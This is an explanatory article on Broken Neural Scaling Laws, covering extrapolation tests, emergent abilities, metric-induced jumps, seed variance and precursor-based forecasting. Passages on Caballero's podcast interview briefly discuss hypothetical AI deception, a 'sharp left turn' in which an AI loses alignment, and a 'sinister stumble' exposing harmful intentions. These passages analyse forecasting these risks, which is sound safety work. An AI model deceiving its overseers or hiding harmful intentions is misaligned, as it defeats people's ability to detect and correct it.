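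The last row of the table shows BNSL's multi-variable successor. Caballero and colleagues tested it on image models that varied in dataset size, training steps and parameter count. It scored 0.040 on Birds 200 and 0.017 on ImageNet, compared with 0.265 and 0.254 for an earlier formula for repeated training data.

Neither these tests nor the paper's "bivariate" results, in which two quantities vary, include the original BNSL. The closest formula in both is a multi-variable version without a floor, and its scores, 0.074 and 0.046 in these tests, are not scores for BNSL. On the robot data, where only compute varied, the successor did worse than BNSL on both datasets.

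Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, show what happens when one-variable BNSL has to describe data with several variables. They ran 18 extrapolation tests on nine collections of training runs, holding out either the runs with the most compute or those with the most data. Their own formula is

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ.

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of examples processed including repeats, and D is the number of distinct examples. The three terms in h represent the effects of too few parameters, too little training, and overfitting. The overfitting term grows with N, so the loss can rise as the model gets larger, even without a break.

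BNSL with two breaks had a higher error than this formula in all 18 tests. On the runs behind Hoffmann's 2022 study of how to balance parameters and data, with the highest-compute runs held out, BNSL's error was 0.067 and this formula's was 0.008. However, Bryant and Liu gave BNSL a single number to summarize each run, so it makes the same forecast for two runs with the same number but different model sizes, whatever its constants are. M4 was also given only a single number per run, and its error was within 0.013 of BNSL's in all nine high-compute tests. Most of the error therefore probably comes from the missing variables. The result is a good reason not to use BNSL on such data, but it is little evidence of how well BNSL extrapolates a single curve.

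*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses one-break BNSL as a baseline for predicting a language model's accuracy on a task from its average loss, fitting a separate curve to each task. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that even a single benchmark is too varied for one curve, because its questions differ in how much compute a model needs before it starts to answer them correctly, how fast it then improves and where it levels off.

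Xu and colleagues' method estimates how often small models of increasing size answer each question correctly, and groups questions with similar patterns. It extrapolates only the groups on which the models improve steadily, then uses the result to estimate the score on the whole benchmark. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the average error across eight benchmarks was 1.55%. They consider piecewise formulas such as BNSL inadequate at this scale, because large models' scores often bend at points that can't be predicted from the smaller models' scores.

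## Whether a jump can be predicted before it happens

Most of the forecasts so far extended a curve whose break was already in the data. Predicting an emergent ability is harder, because the forecast has to come before the ability appears. Whether BNSL can do this depends partly on how "emergent" is defined.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition, that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a plot, performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then climbs well above it. GPT-3, for example, began to add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit numbers at 175 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolation from smaller models alone. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*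 (2025), still uses the term for abrupt gains that are hard to predict.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* instead counts any scaling curve with at least one break as emergent, which includes nearly every plot in the paper. A curve whose log-log slope flattens from −0.3 to −0.2 qualifies, although few people would see a new ability in it. The most extreme cases, such as the paper's example of four-digit addition, combine a large change in slope with a small sharpness constant f, which makes the break abrupt.

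BNSL predicts emergence in the broad sense whenever it extrapolates a bent curve accurately. To predict emergence in the usual sense, it would have to forecast the climb from points where performance is still flat and near random. Those points look the same whether models will never learn the task or will learn it at ten times the scale.

Researchers have misread such a flat curve before. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

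### The four-digit addition experiment

The BNSL paper tests most directly whether a jump can be predicted with the small transformer that learned four-digit addition. The network had only one block, and each run took less than two hours on one graphics chip, so Caballero and his co-authors could do more than a thousand runs at every dataset size, each from a different random starting point (seed).

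The break comes at about 415 examples, but BNSL extrapolated accurately only when the fitted data included runs with at least 720, about 1.7 times as many. The steep drop had already begun by then, so BNSL was forecasting only its continuation. The forecast also covered a short range, since the largest dataset had 1,008 examples, 1.4 times as many as 720.

To test how much of the problem was due to noise, "Broken Neural Scaling Laws" used exact points generated from the fitted curve, as if averaged over infinitely many runs. Extrapolation still worked only when the points reached about 415, where the break occurs.

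The paper draws three conclusions:

- If a break is sharp enough, the fitted data must reach a certain scale, however many runs one averages.
- If another sharp break lies far enough beyond the data, no current method can extrapolate past it.
- If the data extend well past a sharp break, the points before it are often useless.

The second conclusion rules out forecasting a distant, sudden jump. The paper's ethics statement still suggests that BNSL could help forecast new capabilities, such as reasoning, and new behaviors, such as deception. The paper's results make that a reasonable hope only for breaks that are gradual or close.

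The experiment also differs from the cases that Wei and colleagues collected. The small transformer trained directly on addition, whereas GPT-3 learned addition while training to predict text, so even a perfect forecast in this experiment would have covered only upstream performance.

### Why a sharp break gives so little warning

Each break adds the term −c·f·log(1 + (x/d)^(1/f)) to log y. Because log(1 + u) is close to u when u is small, the term well below the break is approximately

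−c·f·(x/d)^(1/f).

This term is the only sign of the break in the early data. Halving the scale divides the term by 2^(1/f), which is 4 when f is 0.5 and 1,024 when f is 0.1.

The table below is an illustration, not a result from the paper. It assumes that c is 1 and that the log error of a single run has a standard deviation of 0.1, so runs typically differ by about 10%. Averaging N runs reduces this noise to 0.1/√N. "Runs needed" is the value of N at which the noise equals the signal.

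| Scale of the runs | Signal, f = 0.1 | Runs needed | Signal, f = 0.5 | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d/4 | 0.0000001 | about a trillion | 0.03 | about 11 |
| d/2 | 0.0001 | about a million | 0.11 | about 1 |
| 0.8d | 0.01 | about 100 | 0.25 | 1 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the rest of the curve is known exactly. Even then, a confident detection, with a signal three times the noise, would take nine times as many runs.

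Detecting a coming break also doesn't show exactly where it is or how big it will be, because the early signal stays the same if c doubles and d grows by a factor of 2^f. With f = 0.5, a break at 1,000 examples with c = 1 looks almost the same from far below as a break at 1,414 examples with c = 2. Only data closer to the break can distinguish them.

If the true curve is a BNSL with a known number of breaks, exact data from any stretch of it would, in principle, determine all the constants. The limit in the noiseless simulation therefore comes from numerical precision and fitting. At a quarter of the break's scale, a signal of 0.0000001 changes a squared log error by only about 10^(−14), which a fitting routine can easily miss. Real experiments are far less precise, so the limit still applies in practice.

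### Caballero's claims in interviews

Caballero discussed the paper with Michaël Trazzi on the podcast The Inside View in late 2022. He said that with enough runs before a break, anywhere from ten to thousands, one can extrapolate perfectly up to the next sharp break. Trazzi added in writing that a forecaster might be able to predict several very gradual breaks in advance, because each one already affects the curve at smaller scales. He considered the cost basically prohibitive for sharp breaks, and he thought the work was of purely theoretical interest for the large language models of the time. The table above supports both points, since a developer who can afford only one run of its largest model can't average the results of a thousand runs.

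In an online discussion of the interview, one commenter objected that the formula can't determine when the next break will occur. Caballero replied that it can if the break is gradual enough and there are very many runs, but not if the break is sharp. This is consistent with the mathematics, but he thereby concedes the objection for sudden jumps, which are what most people mean by emergence.

Trazzi applied the same reasoning to a "sharp left turn", a hypothetical event in which an AI's capabilities suddenly improve across many areas and it loses its alignment, meaning its behavior no longer matches what people want. If such a turn is a break, it should be easier to predict when f is large. But BNSL needs a measured quantity to extrapolate, so a forecast would need good measures of both capability and alignment.

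Trazzi also asked whether models trained close to a break might already be deceptive, which would make collecting the data dangerous. Caballero found this plausible but said that the change isn't dramatic until after the break, so a forecaster with enough seeds wouldn't need runs from the steepest part of the curve. This is consistent with the formula when the break is sharp. In the earlier example with f = 0.1, the error has fallen by only 7% at the break itself. But on the real addition data, the forecast needed runs from well beyond the break, even with a thousand seeds per point.

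Caballero doubted that very fast AI self-improvement would come before a "sinister stumble", an early misstep that exposes an AI's harmful intentions. He expected people to be involved in the first attempts, and noted that developers check expensive training runs every few days. These are his own judgments and don't follow from BNSL.

Caballero's interest in reversals predates the paper. In The Inside View's interview *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, he suggested that alignment concerns the downstream measures that may not keep improving with scale, and he called it an inverse scaling problem for this reason. For example, models might become easier to interpret as they scale, then harder once their concepts pass human comprehension.

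BNSL can express such a reversal, which may give more warning than a sharp drop. If reversals follow a plain sum of power laws, as Caballero's 2026 work suggests, they are gradual. In the earlier example of an error that turns upward near x = 100, the rising term already adds about 0.15 to the log error at x = 10. But a slowly rising term looks much like a floor at that scale, so a forecaster could easily conclude that the curve was leveling off.

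Deception poses a more basic problem. Fitting a curve requires test results, and Caballero acknowledged in the earlier interview that it may be hard to find a test that would reveal deception.

### Jumps produced by the metric

Some jumps come from how researchers score the answers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) considers a task in which a model must get L tokens right, such as the digits of a sum. If the loss per token is u, the model has a chance of e^(−u) of getting one token right and, if the tokens are independent, a chance of e^(−L·u) of getting them all right.

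Suppose the answer has five tokens and the loss per token halves with each tenfold increase in parameters:

| Loss per token | One token right | All five right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 60.7% | 8.2% |
| 0.25 | 77.9% | 28.7% |
| 0.125 | 88.2% | 53.5% |

The loss follows a plain power law throughout, but the first two models could easily both score zero on a 100-question test, and the ability would then seem to appear suddenly.

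Schaeffer and his co-authors tested GPT-3 models on adding four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. With more test questions, they found that even the smaller models gave perfect answers more often than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities identified in BIG-Bench appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade, neither of which gives partial credit.

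For BNSL, this means that the choice of y can matter more than the number of breaks. In the example above, the error rates of the first two models are 99.995% and 99.3%, so their logarithms differ by less than 0.01. Those two points would give almost no evidence of the coming drop. But the negative logarithm of accuracy is L·u, which halves at every step, from 10 to 5 to 2.5 and so on. This is an exact power law with no break, so M1 would extrapolate it perfectly.

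The metric doesn't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved while the usual scores stayed near random, but they couldn't use this to predict the scale at which the scores would rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tipping points even under continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. On two sets of exam-style questions, performance improved only after the pre-training loss fell below a threshold.

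BNSL can use upstream loss as its x variable, so it could represent that threshold as a break. A developer could then forecast when a planned model's loss would reach the threshold, but only after some other model had crossed it and its location was known.

The curve for the BNSL paper's addition task also keeps its bends under a continuous measure. When Caballero and his co-authors plotted cross-entropy, a standard loss, against the number of training steps, the fitted curve had two breaks.

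### Jumps that differ between runs

Chance can also produce jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. As the models grew, the average accuracy rose fairly gradually, but the most common result jumped. Someone training one model per size could therefore see either a jump or steady progress, depending on the seeds.

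The two groups remained separate when the researchers scored the answers with a continuous loss. The researchers found a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last layers 80 times, each time retraining it on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the retrained models scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format. Others scored at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

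BNSL relies on averages, which can hide differences between runs. Averaging a thousand runs with different random seeds produces a smooth curve that is easier to extrapolate, but if half the runs score 0% and half score 100%, a forecast of 50% is wrong for every run. Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting both the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs.

 

Averaging over runs can also create a false reversal. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that mean accuracy fell over part of the size range, while the accuracy of successful runs kept rising. BNSL would fit the mean with extra breaks, although the change was in the share of runs that succeeded.

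Rare successes can also serve as a warning of a jump, because they appear at sizes where most runs still fail. If 5% of runs succeed at some size, twenty runs will include one success on average. This warning is limited because the first successes also appeared abruptly, when the addition models reached three layers or two attention heads per layer.

### Forecasts that use other signals

Recent work on downstream forecasting mostly predicts how an ability grows after it has appeared. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, forecast accuracy on 12 benchmarks from training compute C. Their formula is −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. It has the same form as the power law in the five-token example and only two constants to fit, A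 and α.

Researchers compared a simple formula with one-break BNSL on models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fitted data. The simple formula's predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average and BNSL's by 2.5, and each was more accurate on six benchmarks. BNSL's extra constants therefore did not improve accuracy overall. The comparison doesn't test whether emergence can be predicted, because the researchers fitted the simple formula only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing.

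Forecasters can get data from beyond a break by making the break occur at a smaller scale. Zhao and colleagues cite 2024 work by Snell and others, who found that some abilities emerge at smaller scales if developers fine-tune the models on the task. Forecasters could then fit BNSL to the whole transition in small models, but they would still need to know how far fine-tuning had moved the break.

The multi-variable successor to BNSL might offer a related way to predict a jump. Caballero and colleagues still describe predicting new capabilities as essential to safety, and in part of their formula the position of a break in one quantity depends on the others. For instance, with N parameters and D training examples, a break might occur wherever N^p·D^q reaches a fixed value. A small model trained on a lot of data could then cross the break using little compute and indicate where a larger model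 would cross. This works only if some combination of N and D that crosses the break is within the available compute.

Another approach is to track precursors inside the network, structures that form before a capability appears. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used them to predict when individual training runs would gain a capability. To measure false alarms, Howe built 33 models that lacked the data or architecture needed to gain the capability. OLMo-2, a publicly available language model, had the precursor after a billion tokens of training but did not yet have the capability.

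Such a precursor can change while accuracy is flat, so it provides information that a BNSL fitted to accuracy alone would lack. Howe's results cover small models and capabilities with known precursors, and they give no warning of an ability that nobody has thought to look for.
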